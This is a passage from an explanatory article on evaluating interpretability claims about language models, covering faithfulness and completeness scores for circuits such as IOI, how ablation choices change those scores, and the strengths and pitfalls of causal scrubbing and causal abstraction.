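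Conmy and colleagues had earlier counted that connection as part of the correct circuit, so three automatic search methods that missed it appeared to fail. All three used resampling or an approximation to it. When Miller and colleagues judged them against the circuit that is correct under resampling, all three recovered it perfectly. A task is not fully defined until researchers choose an ablation. For IOI, zero ablation also tests the parts that make a name the likely next word, while mean ablation over similar sentences tests only the choice between names.

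### The formulas

A faithfulness score compares the circuit with two reference points, the full model and a model with everything ablated:

Faithfulness score = (circuit alone − everything ablated) ÷ (full model − everything ablated)

Each term is a measure of the behaviour, such as the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John", averaged over the test sentences. Subtracting the fully ablated result stops a circuit from getting credit for what would happen without it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, pair this formula with one for completeness, which measures what the rest of the model can do without the circuit:

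Completeness score = (circuit ablated − everything ablated) ÷ (full model − everything ablated)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness score of 1 and a completeness score of 0. A lower completeness score means a more complete circuit.

Here is an example with invented numbers for IOI.

| What runs normally | Gap between "Mary" and "John" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The full model | 3.5 | 1 (by definition) |
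| Nothing | −0.5 | 0 (by definition) |
| Only the circuit | 2.7 | Faithfulness 0.8 |
| Everything except the circuit | 0.7 | Completeness 0.3 |
| Only the circuit, minus two heads | 4.3 | Faithfulness 1.2 |

The circuit alone recovers 3.2 of the 4 points between the two reference values, so its faithfulness score is 0.8. The rest of the model alone recovers 1.2 points, which gives a completeness score of 0.3. The two scores need not add up to 1, because the parts of a network affect one another.

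In the last row, the researcher has dropped two heads that lower the logit of the right name, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small. The remaining circuit does the task better than the full model, so its faithfulness score is above 1. But a score of 1.2 is as far from matching the full model as 0.8 is, and the circuit now lacks two heads that the model uses. A researcher who treats higher scores as better will leave such heads out.

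The way a summary treats scores above 1 can change which method ranks higher. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared a new search method with an existing one on twelve combinations of model and task. The existing method did better on a summary that rewards scores above 1, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model's performance. On a summary that penalises any distance from 1, the existing method got 1.0 out of a possible 12, and the new method got 9.1.

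A third property, minimality, means that a circuit has no unnecessary parts. Some researchers report only what fraction of the model's connections the circuit contains. Others remove each part and check whether anything changes, but that check can mislead when another part compensates for the one removed.

### Backup components

In the hand-built XOR network, removing either pair of neurons leaves the answers unchanged. If two heads are redundant in this way, a researcher who ablates one head at a time would conclude that neither is involved. A circuit that contains only one of them can still have a perfect faithfulness score.

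Philosophers of causation discuss the same problem using an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw seems to make no difference. It does make a difference if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, because then the bottle would not have broken without her throw.

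Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablate some heads while holding later ones at their normal values, so that the later heads cannot compensate. In the IOI circuit, the name movers had an effect of 0.14 under ordinary ablation and their backups 0.74, which would suggest that the backups are the main mechanism. With compensation blocked, the name movers had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

Researchers rarely know in advance which heads to hold fixed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over random choices. When they instead held every eligible later head fixed, their search found worse circuits on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. Holding heads fixed to block compensation also puts the network in a state it would not reach by itself. It seems safer to treat single ablations as one-sided evidence, because a large effect shows that a part matters under that ablation, but a small effect doesn't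 show that the part is idle.

### Small circuits that the model can do without

Redundancy can also give a circuit a high faithfulness score when the model barely depends on it. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only 8 can be active at a time, which makes individual neurons easier to interpret. For each of 16 prompts, they looked for a small set of neurons that could produce the expected next word with all other neurons set to zero.

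For 15 of the prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep at least 95 per cent of the word's original probability. The median was 12. Korznikov and colleagues then did the reverse, removing each circuit from the intact model.

| End of prompt and next word | Neurons | Share of probability with the circuit alone | Share left after removing the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "looked in the" → mirror | 3 | 0.961 | 0.905 |
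| "find the hidden" → treasure | 12 | 0.954 | 0.606 |
| "started to" → read | 10 | 0.961 | 0.596 |
| "looking for something to" → eat | 11 | 0.956 | 0.198 |
| "felt much" → better | 10 | 0.973 | 0.044 |
| "at the dinner" → table | 19 | 0.961 | 0.008 |

Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", but the model can largely predict the word without them. Removing even a 20-neuron circuit for this prompt left 62.5 per cent of the word's probability. In four of the 15 cases, more than half of the word's probability remained after the circuit was removed. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways that support the same word. The circuits are still far from arbitrary, since removing 11 random neurons left the probability of "eat" almost unchanged.

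The circuits contain only MLP neurons, so the attention heads keep running in both tests and may contribute to the scores. The scores are also simple ratios that don't subtract what the model would predict without any MLP neurons. A three-neuron circuit may therefore look more capable than it is. But the usual objection to zero ablation is weaker here, because nearly all of this model's neurons are already at zero.

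Not every circuit is so dispensable. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B scored close to perfect on both faithfulness and completeness for subject–verb agreement. But removal tests can mislead too, because a circuit might include general-purpose parts whose loss would damage performance on almost any task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked for this in Qwen3-1.7B. On four of five tasks, removing the attention heads found by a popular search method did about as much damage as removing those found by the best methods. But the method found many of the same heads for different tasks, and for three of the five tasks, removing the heads damaged other tasks more than the target task.

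### How much the score depends on the method

Faithfulness scores can depend on how the ablation is done. Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovered 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's score gap. In 2024, Miller and colleagues recalculated this figure with other reasonable methods and got results from below 0 to above 100 per cent. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating at every token, instead of only where a head is inactive in the circuit, also lowered the scores. Cutting connections instead of whole components raised them, and the version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis had a median well above 100 per cent.

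The score also depended on whether the gaps were averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the gap is 8 for the full model and 4 for the circuit on one sentence, and 1 and 3 on another. Dividing the average gaps gives 78 per cent, but averaging the two percentages gives 175 per cent. Wang and colleagues had used the first method. Scores also varied widely between sentences, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent, so the average can be near 100 per cent even if the circuit behaves differently from the model on many sentences.

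Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same method. Their results show that the IOI circuit's faithfulness score of 87 per cent depends on the test as well as the circuit, but they do not show that the circuit is wrong.

A score also needs something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into statistical tests. The three strictest are:

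- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection matters more than removing a connection from a randomly added path.

They applied the tests to two Tracr circuits and four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers. Two of those four come from small models. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The other two, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits, come from GPT-2 small. In the Greater-Than task, a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" should continue with a number above 73.

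| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both circuits) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These tests are demanding, and the equivalence test can give odd results. A circuit that is always very slightly worse than the model fails it, while one that is much better on half the prompts and much worse on the rest passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no evidence against the circuit, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real problem.

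The circuits did better on easier tests. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections, so they are clearly not arbitrary. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than connections and a fifth of the IOI connections without reducing faithfulness. Strangely, ablating either circuit by resampling did more damage than ablating the whole model, though this did not happen under zero ablation.

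### Can the score pick the better of two circuits?

Researchers also use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits, and automatic search methods use them to decide which connections to keep. Scores that change with the method of measurement might still be good enough for this, as long as the better circuit gets the higher score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better circuit does score higher in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*.

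They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither could score higher just by containing more of the model. Their main faithfulness score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. They then counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 new prompts, even when the model was wrong. For Greater-Than, they counted how often the circuit gave a later year. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

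To separate scoring from searching, Geng and colleagues first made circuits without a search method. They took published circuits and replaced randomly chosen components, from a single one up to 75 per cent of them, with others from outside the circuit. The table shows the percentage of pairs of edited circuits that the score misranked under each ablation. In the acronym task, the model completes an acronym from the words it stands for.

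| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Docstring | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronym | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

On Greater-Than, the score under zero ablation ranked pairs of circuits less accurately than chance. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher score did worse on the new prompts by an average of 25.5 percentage points. Geng and colleagues also tested ten small models from InterpBench, a benchmark of networks with known mechanisms. On one task, the score under zero ablation misranked 72 per cent of the comparisons between the known mechanism and an edited circuit, and the circuit with the higher score matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

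They then compared circuits from four automatic search methods on the same four tasks. Under resampling, the score misranked between 13.2 and 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. Across all these pairs, the main score misranked 18 per cent, and two other scores misranked 16.4 and 17.6 per cent. For some pairs, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher.

The average loss in the misranked pairs was only 0.9 to 2 percentage points, which makes these percentages less alarming. With 100 new prompts and three substitute inputs for each, one changed answer changes the result by a third of a point on a task with one answer per prompt, so many of the pairs may have been close to ties. The edited circuits give better evidence of serious mistakes, since 333 of their 2,879 misrankings under resampling involved a loss of at least 5 points.

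Geng and colleagues suspected that ablation puts the circuit in an unnatural setting, because the signals it receives from outside are replaced with substitutes. One circuit may work better with these substitutes than another. To test this, they selected from the search results 100 pairs of circuits that the score misranked on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of outside connections, each time restoring the signals that those connections carry in the intact model. For 96 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

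This is good evidence that the substitutes contribute to the mistakes. It doesn't provide a better score, because the restored signals may supply information that a circuit could not have computed. With up to 50 attempts per pair, some restorations may also succeed by chance, although requiring them to work on new prompts reduces that risk.

The main difficulty is that Geng and colleagues always measured behaviour on the new prompts under resampling, even when they calculated the faithfulness score under zero ablation. The jump from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent on Greater-Than therefore shows that the two ablations give different results, but not which one is right. If they had measured behaviour under zero ablation, the resampling scores might have looked unreliable instead. The results from the search methods under resampling avoid this problem, but they still compare two measures of output.

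Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the model's mechanism, and their data suggest the same. On all ten InterpBench tasks, circuits found by one of the search methods matched the model at least as often, on average, as the known mechanism did. Those circuits might contain the essential parts of the known mechanism, but matching the model's answers can't show that they do.

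### What a high score leaves open

If a circuit gets a high faithfulness score because it still gives the right answers when everything outside it carries substitute activations, it can turn the differences between the test inputs into those answers on its own. An explanation that leaves out a step essential to this should get a low score, unless the substitute activations happen to supply the step. A low completeness score makes it unlikely that a full backup exists elsewhere in the model. Both conclusions apply only to the inputs and the ablation used in the test.

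Neither score tests the labels given to the components, because the formulas use only a list of components. If Wang and colleagues had swapped the labels "S-inhibition heads" and "name movers", the circuit's score would have been the same. Ablation had the same weakness with the network that recognises multiples of nine, where it could not establish whether the network divided or added digits.

A circuit can have a high score even if nobody has explained how it works. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program that finds circuits in GPT-2 small by cutting connections. On seven tasks it was not trained on, the program found circuits with scores between 0.83 and 0.997. Removing these circuits almost eliminated the behaviour. Khadka notes that the method automates the search but not the interpretation of what each component computes.

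This is a problem for coherent explanations in particular. A score of 87 per cent mainly supports the choice of heads, but readers can easily take it as support for a paper's convincing story about finding, suppressing and copying names. The claims about what each head does need separate evidence, such as Wang and colleagues' copying test.

To test a label, researchers need a prediction that depends on it. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, interpreted one neuron in the circuit that predicts "eat" as a neuron for hunger. When they set its activation to a large negative value, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, while unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely. This is what we would expect if the neuron represents hunger, but also if it promotes words for eating whether or not anyone in the story is hungry. The test also put the network in a state that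 cannot occur naturally, because neurons in this model never output negative values. Causal scrubbing uses labels more systematically, because they determine which activations a researcher may swap.

### Stronger checks

Reporting several ablations side by side is an easy improvement. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this and also tests whether repeated searches find the same circuit and whether the circuit survives rewording. The software gives no score when the full model barely differs from the baseline, because dividing by such a small difference can produce almost any value. If a circuit scores well under zero, mean and resampling ablation, its score is unlikely to depend on one unusual substitute. If the scores differ, the pattern may be informative, as it was for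 the connection that carried positions in the Tracr model.

Comparing a circuit with random circuits of equal size shows whether its score is better than chance, but this is usually an easy test to pass. Each of the 75 copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found scored better than all 100 random sets of connections it was compared with. In Khadka's study, random circuits of the same size scored zero on every new task. Most random sets of connections probably contain no working route from input to output, so a circuit can beat them and still be poor. Shi and colleagues set a harder test by building their random circuits from complete paths and making some of them much larger than the circuit under test.

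Comparing a circuit with random components is more informative when the circuit does not clearly perform better. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting language models to languages with little training data, found such a case in a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. Under zero ablation, keeping only a random set of heads preserved performance nearly as well as keeping only the circuit. However, removing the random heads did much less damage than removing the circuit. The first test alone would have given little reason to prefer the circuit.

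Held-out inputs can reveal that a circuit fits only the examples used to find it, especially when they differ from those examples in form as well as wording. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports IOI circuits from GPT-2 that contain 5 per cent of the model's connections. A circuit found on ordinary sentences with two people scored 0.07 on that kind of sentence, −0.41 on sentences with filler and −0.62 on sentences that mentioned three people. This is an extreme case, since the circuit was poor even on the kind of sentence used to find it, but testing it only on sentences with the same structure and different names would not have revealed the much lower scores.

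Of these remedies, only models with known mechanisms let researchers directly check the labels as well as the list of parts. If a researcher says that a component of a Tracr model counts characters, others can check that claim against the program behind the model. But such models may be easier to explain than ordinary ones. Geng and colleagues found that, across the circuits from the four search methods, the score under resampling misranked 8.7 per cent of pairs in the InterpBench models, compared with 18 per cent for the four tasks with published circuits. The tasks and circuits also differed, so the models may not explain the whole gap. Still, a method that works on a known mechanism could be much less reliable on a model whose mechanism nobody knows.

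## What does causal scrubbing test, and which false hypotheses pass it?

The result of causal scrubbing, unlike a faithfulness score, depends on the labels given to a circuit's parts, because the labels determine which activations should be interchangeable. For example, if a head in the IOI circuit carries only the position of the repeated name, its activation on one sentence should work equally well in any other sentence where the repeated name is in the same position. Researchers make many such swaps at once and check whether the network can still do its task.

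Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed causal scrubbing at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and described it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022). They wanted a standard test to replace ablations that researchers had designed case by case.

### From an explanation to a set of swaps

A hypothesis for causal scrubbing has three parts. The first is a graph of the model that divides its computation into steps, such as the output of each attention head. The second is an interpretation graph, a simpler graph whose steps a person can understand, such as checking whether a sentence repeats a name. The third is a mapping that pairs each step of the interpretation with a part of the network. The mapping specifies where the network represents a feature but not how the activations encode it. Any part of the network left out of the mapping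 counts as unimportant.

The test works backwards from the network's output:

1. Pick a reference input at random. Its correct answer is the one the network has to give.
2. For each important part that feeds the output, pick another input at random from those that have the same value for the feature paired with that part.
3. For the unimportant parts, use activations from an input picked with no restriction.
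4. Treat each input from step 2 as the new reference for its part, and repeat the process for whatever feeds that part, back to the start of the network.
5. Run the network on this patchwork of inputs, record how well it does, and average over many repetitions.

An attention head may feed several later parts of the network, so causal scrubbing treats each path separately and can use a different input on each one.

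Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes three numbers. Under the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D uses the results from A and B to check whether at least one of them is. The hypothesis also treats the third number and another part, C, as unimportant.

Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7), so the right answer is "yes". For D, we can use any other input whose answer is "yes", such as (8, 0, 4). A then needs an input whose first number is greater than 3, as it is in (8, 0, 4), so we might use (4, 1, 9). B needs an input whose second number is not greater than 3, again as in (8, 0, 4), so we might use (2, 3, 5). The other two numbers in A's and B's inputs are random, and C runs on an entirely random input. If the hypothesis is true, A outputs "yes", B outputs "no" and D outputs "yes",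 which is the right answer for (5, 6, 7) although none of the numbers came from that input.

If A really checks whether the first number is greater than 5, it outputs "no" for the 4. The network then answers incorrectly, and its performance drops. An ordinary ablation of C would not have revealed this mistake, because the hypothesis includes the right parts and is wrong only about what A does.

Performance here usually means loss, a number that is higher when the network's predictions are worse. Chan and colleagues compare the loss after scrubbing with the original loss and with the loss when they shuffle the correct answers at random:

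Loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (shuffled loss − original loss)

A perfect hypothesis should recover 100 per cent of the loss. The figure can be negative or above 100, and Chan and colleagues advise against reading it as a fraction.

### The parenthesis checker

Chan and colleagues ran their main test on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, as "(())" is and "())(" is not. It has three layers with two heads each, and it is right 99.99 per cent of the time on random strings of up to 40 parentheses. They had already studied it by hand and thought it made two checks. The count check is whether the string has as many opening as closing parentheses. The running check is whether the opening ones ever outnumber the closing ones when the string is read from right to left. They thought head 0.0, in the first layer, computed the proportion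 of opening parentheses from each position to the end, the MLPs turned these proportions into results for the two checks, and three later heads passed the results on.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads pass on the count check and one passes on the running check | 0.52 | 88% |
| The same, but the count check also requires the string to start with "(" | 0.30 | 93% |
| As in the row above, with the count check relying on head 0.0 at the first parenthesis | 0.55 | 88% |
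| As in the 93% row, with the running check made separately at each position | 0.97 | 77% |
| The same, with a more accurate account of where head 0.0 attends | 0.68 | 84% |
| Detailed accounts of both checks together | 1.22 | 72% |

Chan and colleagues concluded that their general account held up well but some of the details did not. Their score of 88 per cent is less impressive than it looks, though, because only about 26 per cent of the strings are balanced. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26 per cent chance of balance would have a loss of about 0.57, which counts as 87 per cent recovered. The shuffled loss of 4.30 is easy to beat because the network is very confident, and confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. Accuracy is easier to interpret. Under the combined hypothesis the network was still right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for always answering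 "unbalanced".

The same point applies to the claim that the count check relies on head 0.0. In a control experiment, Chan and colleagues gave the head a random input on the relevant routes, and the network still recovered 84 per cent of the loss, so only four of the 88 percentage points depend on the head carrying the right information. They considered the difference significant, and it does support the claim, but far less strongly than a reader would infer from the 88 per cent alone.

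The hypothesis in the top row of the table recovers 88 per cent, although it labels the heads with a count check that is subtly wrong. The heads also respond to whether the string starts with "(". Chan and colleagues knew this from their earlier work, but they point out that someone with only the 88 per cent score would have had no clear reason to look for a better label. The two versions of the check agree on most strings, balanced or unbalanced, so swaps based on the wrong version rarely lower the score.

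### Why detail usually lowers the score

The vaguest hypothesis about this network is that its output represents whether the string is balanced. This permits swaps only between outputs for strings with the same correct answer, so it recovers 100 per cent of the loss but explains nothing about the mechanism. Adding detail to the hypothesis permits more swaps between activations, and any inaccuracy in that detail can then lower the percentage of loss recovered.

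Small inaccuracies add up quickly in the running check. The head that passes on its result should signal "unbalanced" if the check fails at any position, so one misleading activation is enough to change the answer. If each of 40 separately chosen activations had a 2 per cent chance of being misleading, at least one would be misleading 55 per cent of the time. When Chan and colleagues split the running check by position, the network became strongly biased towards "unbalanced", and the score fell from 93 to 77 per cent. Errors in different parts of the explanation also added up, as the loss under the combined hypothesis was about the sum of the losses for its two halves.

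A low score for a detailed hypothesis may therefore reflect many small errors or one serious one. A vague hypothesis with a high score is also not necessarily better than a detailed one with a lower score. Chan and colleagues generally prefer more specific explanations but offer no formula for weighing specificity against loss.

Chan and colleagues added detail to the hypothesis that had scored 77 per cent by dividing the activation at each position into several components, which they drew from different strings. The score rose to 81 per cent with one division and 84 per cent with a finer one. They did not think the improvement was justified. Some activations contained a stray signal that the string was unbalanced, and mixing components from several strings diluted this signal. The hypothesis also permitted drawing all the components from the same string, which would still have given a score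 of 77 per cent.

A more accurate account of head 0.0 had also raised the score from 77 to 84 per cent. A real improvement and an artefact had thus both raised the score, and one could tell them apart only by understanding the experiment.

### The textbook account of induction heads

Chan and colleagues also tested a well-known explanation of how language models continue repeated text. If a passage contains "Dursley" and later reaches "Durs", a model should predict "ley". In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it. An induction head in the second layer then finds the token marked "urs" and copies it. The test used a two-layer model with only attention heads and covered tokens where repetition was likely to help. Replacing the output of the model's two induction heads with their output on another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The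 percentages below are shares of this increase, so they are not comparable with those for the parenthesis checker.

Tested individually, the claim about what the induction heads copy recovered 90 per cent of the gap, the claim about how they recognise the earlier token 79 per cent, and the claim about what they look for 51 per cent. All three together recovered only 35 per cent.

| Version of the hypothesis | Gap recovered |
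|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| Include the average effect of every first-layer head on the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Use the last three tokens when matching | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed when matching | 91% |
| Replace that exemption with a simple rule for three of the heads | 86% |
| Add special cases for quotation marks, "a", "an", "to" and full stops | 89% |

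The standard account is coherent, since each head supplies exactly what the next one needs. It is partly right, but it omits several other sources of information that this model uses. The 35 per cent score did not surprise Chan and colleagues, and some of the researchers behind the original work on induction heads predicted it roughly correctly when asked. They may have understood the standard account as a simplification, while many readers would not.

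Leaving the four heads unscrubbed gave the highest score because the hypothesis then specified less about what they compute. Chan and colleagues preferred more specific rules, even with a slightly lower score. Their final hypothesis is more accurate than the standard account but much more complicated.

### False hypotheses with perfect scores

Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, built small computations whose workings they knew to find out when causal scrubbing gives the wrong result. One computation added four digits in a fixed order, and they tested a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. The loss ranked the hypotheses sensibly for this computation. It was 0 for the true order and for the order that only switched the first two digits, which makes no difference to the calculation. The other orders had higher losses, which generally rose with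 the number of wrong steps. Random answers had a loss of 68.2.

Causal scrubbing passed false hypotheses when errors cancelled out. Scheurer and colleagues used a poor model of the XOR task, where the right answer is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The model always returns the first bit, but the false hypothesis that it returns the second bit passed. In another example, the model adds a list of numbers but always gives a total that is 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis that the model ignores it also passed.

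| Model | False hypothesis | Original loss | Scrubbed loss | Loss with random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the first bit | Returns the second bit | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Adds the numbers, plus 2 | Ignores the last number | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The XOR example is extreme because the model does no better than random answers, so its score cannot fall. The other model does have behavior to explain. Swapping the last number from 1 to −1 lowers the total by 2, which reduces the error to 0. Swapping it from −1 to 1 increases the error to 4. Each of these swaps happens a quarter of the time, and in the remaining half the number stays the same and the error is 2. The average error is therefore still 2, even though the model uses the last number.

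Scheurer and colleagues think this kind of cancellation is more likely when a model does badly at the task, because the swaps can then correct its mistakes. They make no claim about how often it happens in trained networks.

Chan and colleagues had found that an incomplete hypothesis can also pass when the effects of the parts it omits cancel out. Suppose an induction head adds 10 to the score of the right word, an inhibitory head subtracts 3, and other parts add 3. The total is 10, so a hypothesis that mentions only the induction head seems to explain the whole score. Chan and colleagues expect exact cancellation to be rare, but researchers could produce it by accident if they keep adding helpful parts to a hypothesis until its total matches the model's. The negative name movers in the IOI circuit are inhibitory heads of this kind.

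A more contrived example shows that a hypothesis can even add information that the model lacks. A model is asked for a bit that it can't compute, and it can either guess or answer "I don't know" and score 0. In easy rounds a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. In hard rounds a correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know". The false hypothesis is that the model guesses in easy rounds and gives the correct answer in hard ones. In a hard round, causal scrubbing can then replace the input with one from an easy round where the model's guess happens to match the hard round's correct answer. If the two kinds of round are equally common, this happens in half of the hard rounds and earns the model 10 points each time, which raises its average score from 0.25 to about 2.6. The score rises because the researcher chooses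 the swaps using the correct answers, which the model can't compute.

### Different steps, same answers

Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish hypotheses that differ only in how a single step computes its output. Scheurer and colleagues built a computation that compares two positive digits. Their hypothesis used a different formula that gives the same answer for every such pair, and it had a loss of 0, compared with 0.49 for random answers. A reader pointed out that the two formulas agree only when both numbers have the same sign, so anyone who relied on the false formula for numbers with different signs could make mistakes.

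A more detailed hypothesis sometimes solves this problem. If the hypothesis is only that part of a network sorts a list, causal scrubbing can't show which sorting method that part uses. A commenter on the paper noted that a hypothesis with separate steps for one sorting method would fail if the network used another, because the intermediate values would differ.

But a hypothesis with intermediate steps can also pass for the wrong reason. The earlier network recognises multiples of nine by adding the digits and checking for 9 or 18. A false hypothesis is that it divides by nine, stores the remainder, and checks whether the remainder is zero. The test can swap 1 with 19 because they have the same remainder. Their digit sums are 1 and 10, and neither is 9 or 18, so the network still outputs "no". No permitted swap changes the output, because a number and its digit sum always have the same remainder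 when divided by nine. The hypothesis therefore gets a perfect score even though the network never divides by nine.

The claim that the network divides is false, even though one could say it represents the remainder, since the remainder can be worked out from the digit sum. To test whether it divides, a researcher would have to describe the steps before the remainder or measure the stored value directly.

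### What a pass and a failure mean

In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a Redwood researcher accepted the examples and suggested viewing causal scrubbing as a way to derive a demanding prediction from a hypothesis. The prediction is that average performance will survive all permitted swaps. A false hypothesis can imply a true prediction, so passing does not prove the hypothesis. The researcher regretted that the original paper had presented the method as a test of hypotheses.

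A failure is much more informative than a pass, because a hypothesis cannot be completely true if its permitted swaps change the result. The Redwood researcher answered the complaint that causal scrubbing sets too high a standard for circuits by arguing that the swaps should do no harm if the claimed structure is really there. This seems right for the exact hypothesis under test, but most explanations are approximations, and the researcher was unsure how bad a middling score is. In the induction result, the standard account failed as a complete explanation but still identified heads that matter.

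### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to compare losses one input at a time. In the example with the extra 2, this would show that the scrubbed model has errors of 0 and 4, while the original model always has an error of 2. Redwood had begun to do this by the time Scheurer and colleagues published their results. Another commenter proposed comparing the scrubbed outputs directly with the original ones, without using the correct answers.

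The Redwood researcher objected that this would penalise an explanation for failing to predict noise. If random interference in a network does not affect its average performance, an explanation of why the network performs well need not cover the interference. The commenter replied that a part of the network that seems harmless might matter on other inputs. Which of them is right depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to predict behaviour in new situations has good reason to prefer the stricter comparison, because they cannot know in advance which irregularities will stay harmless.

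Chan and colleagues proposed a more ambitious repair, which they credit largely to the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). An adversary may add claims to a hypothesis, and a swap is permitted only if both the original hypothesis and the added claims permit it. If the added claims change the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important.

This works on the XOR example, where the model gives the right answer for 00 and 10 and the wrong one for 01 and 11. If the adversary forbids swaps between 01 and 11 but still allows them between 00 and 10, the swaps can no longer correct any mistakes. They still spoil half of the right answers, so the loss rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

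The same strategy fails on the example with the extra 2. The replacement is random, so swaps that raise the error are balanced by swaps that lower it, whichever swaps the adversary forbids. A commenter suggested letting the adversary choose the replacement too. Always using 1 as the last number would raise the average error from 2 to 3 and expose the false hypothesis. But Scheurer and colleagues note that a worst-case score is probably less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is.

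A harder problem is that the adversary may want to divide the network into different parts than the original hypothesis does. Two divisions can be impossible to combine even when both describe the network's calculations correctly. Chan and colleagues reported in 2022 that ARC had worked on this problem without solving it. They also expected the combined explanations to be too complicated for people to understand.

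### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) places causal scrubbing within a broader theory of when a simple algorithm accurately describes a network. In this theory, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm and the corresponding interventions on the network always have matching effects.

The usual test is an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on a base input but sets the activations paired with one of the algorithm's variables to the values they take on a source input. The researcher then makes the same change in the algorithm and compares the two answers. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such experiments in which the answers agree.

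Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Suppose only the first pair matches in the base input, so the answer is "false", and the second pair matches in the source input. If the researcher copies the source's result for the second pair into the base run, the algorithm has two matching pairs and answers "true". The network should switch to "true" as well. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow this algorithm and confirmed by computer that the two agreed in every case. There are 81 possible inputs, so replacing both results at once already gives 531,441 combinations of one base and two sources.

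Causal scrubbing only makes swaps that should leave the answer unchanged if the hypothesis is true. Interchange interventions also replace a value with a different one and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts, which makes them better at catching some false hypotheses. If someone claims that a model returns the second bit when it really returns the first, copying in a different second bit from another input should change the answer, but it doesn't. Averaging the losses cannot hide this mismatch, because the test compares the model's answer with the algorithm's in each experiment.

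Causal scrubbing is more demanding than a typical interchange intervention in another respect. It replaces activations on every connection in the network, including the supposedly unimportant ones, and mixes many inputs in a single run. A typical interchange intervention changes one or two variables and leaves the rest of the network alone, so it may not reveal that the network depends on something outside the explanation.

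Interchange interventions share some of the weaknesses of causal scrubbing. They compare final answers, so the false account of the network that recognises multiples of nine would pass here too. Their results depend on how a researcher pairs activations with variables, and a sufficiently complicated pairing can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network. Lin and Liu add that the method assumes the network still matches the algorithm after the intervention, and they want researchers to state this assumption.

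### Use in 2025 and 2026

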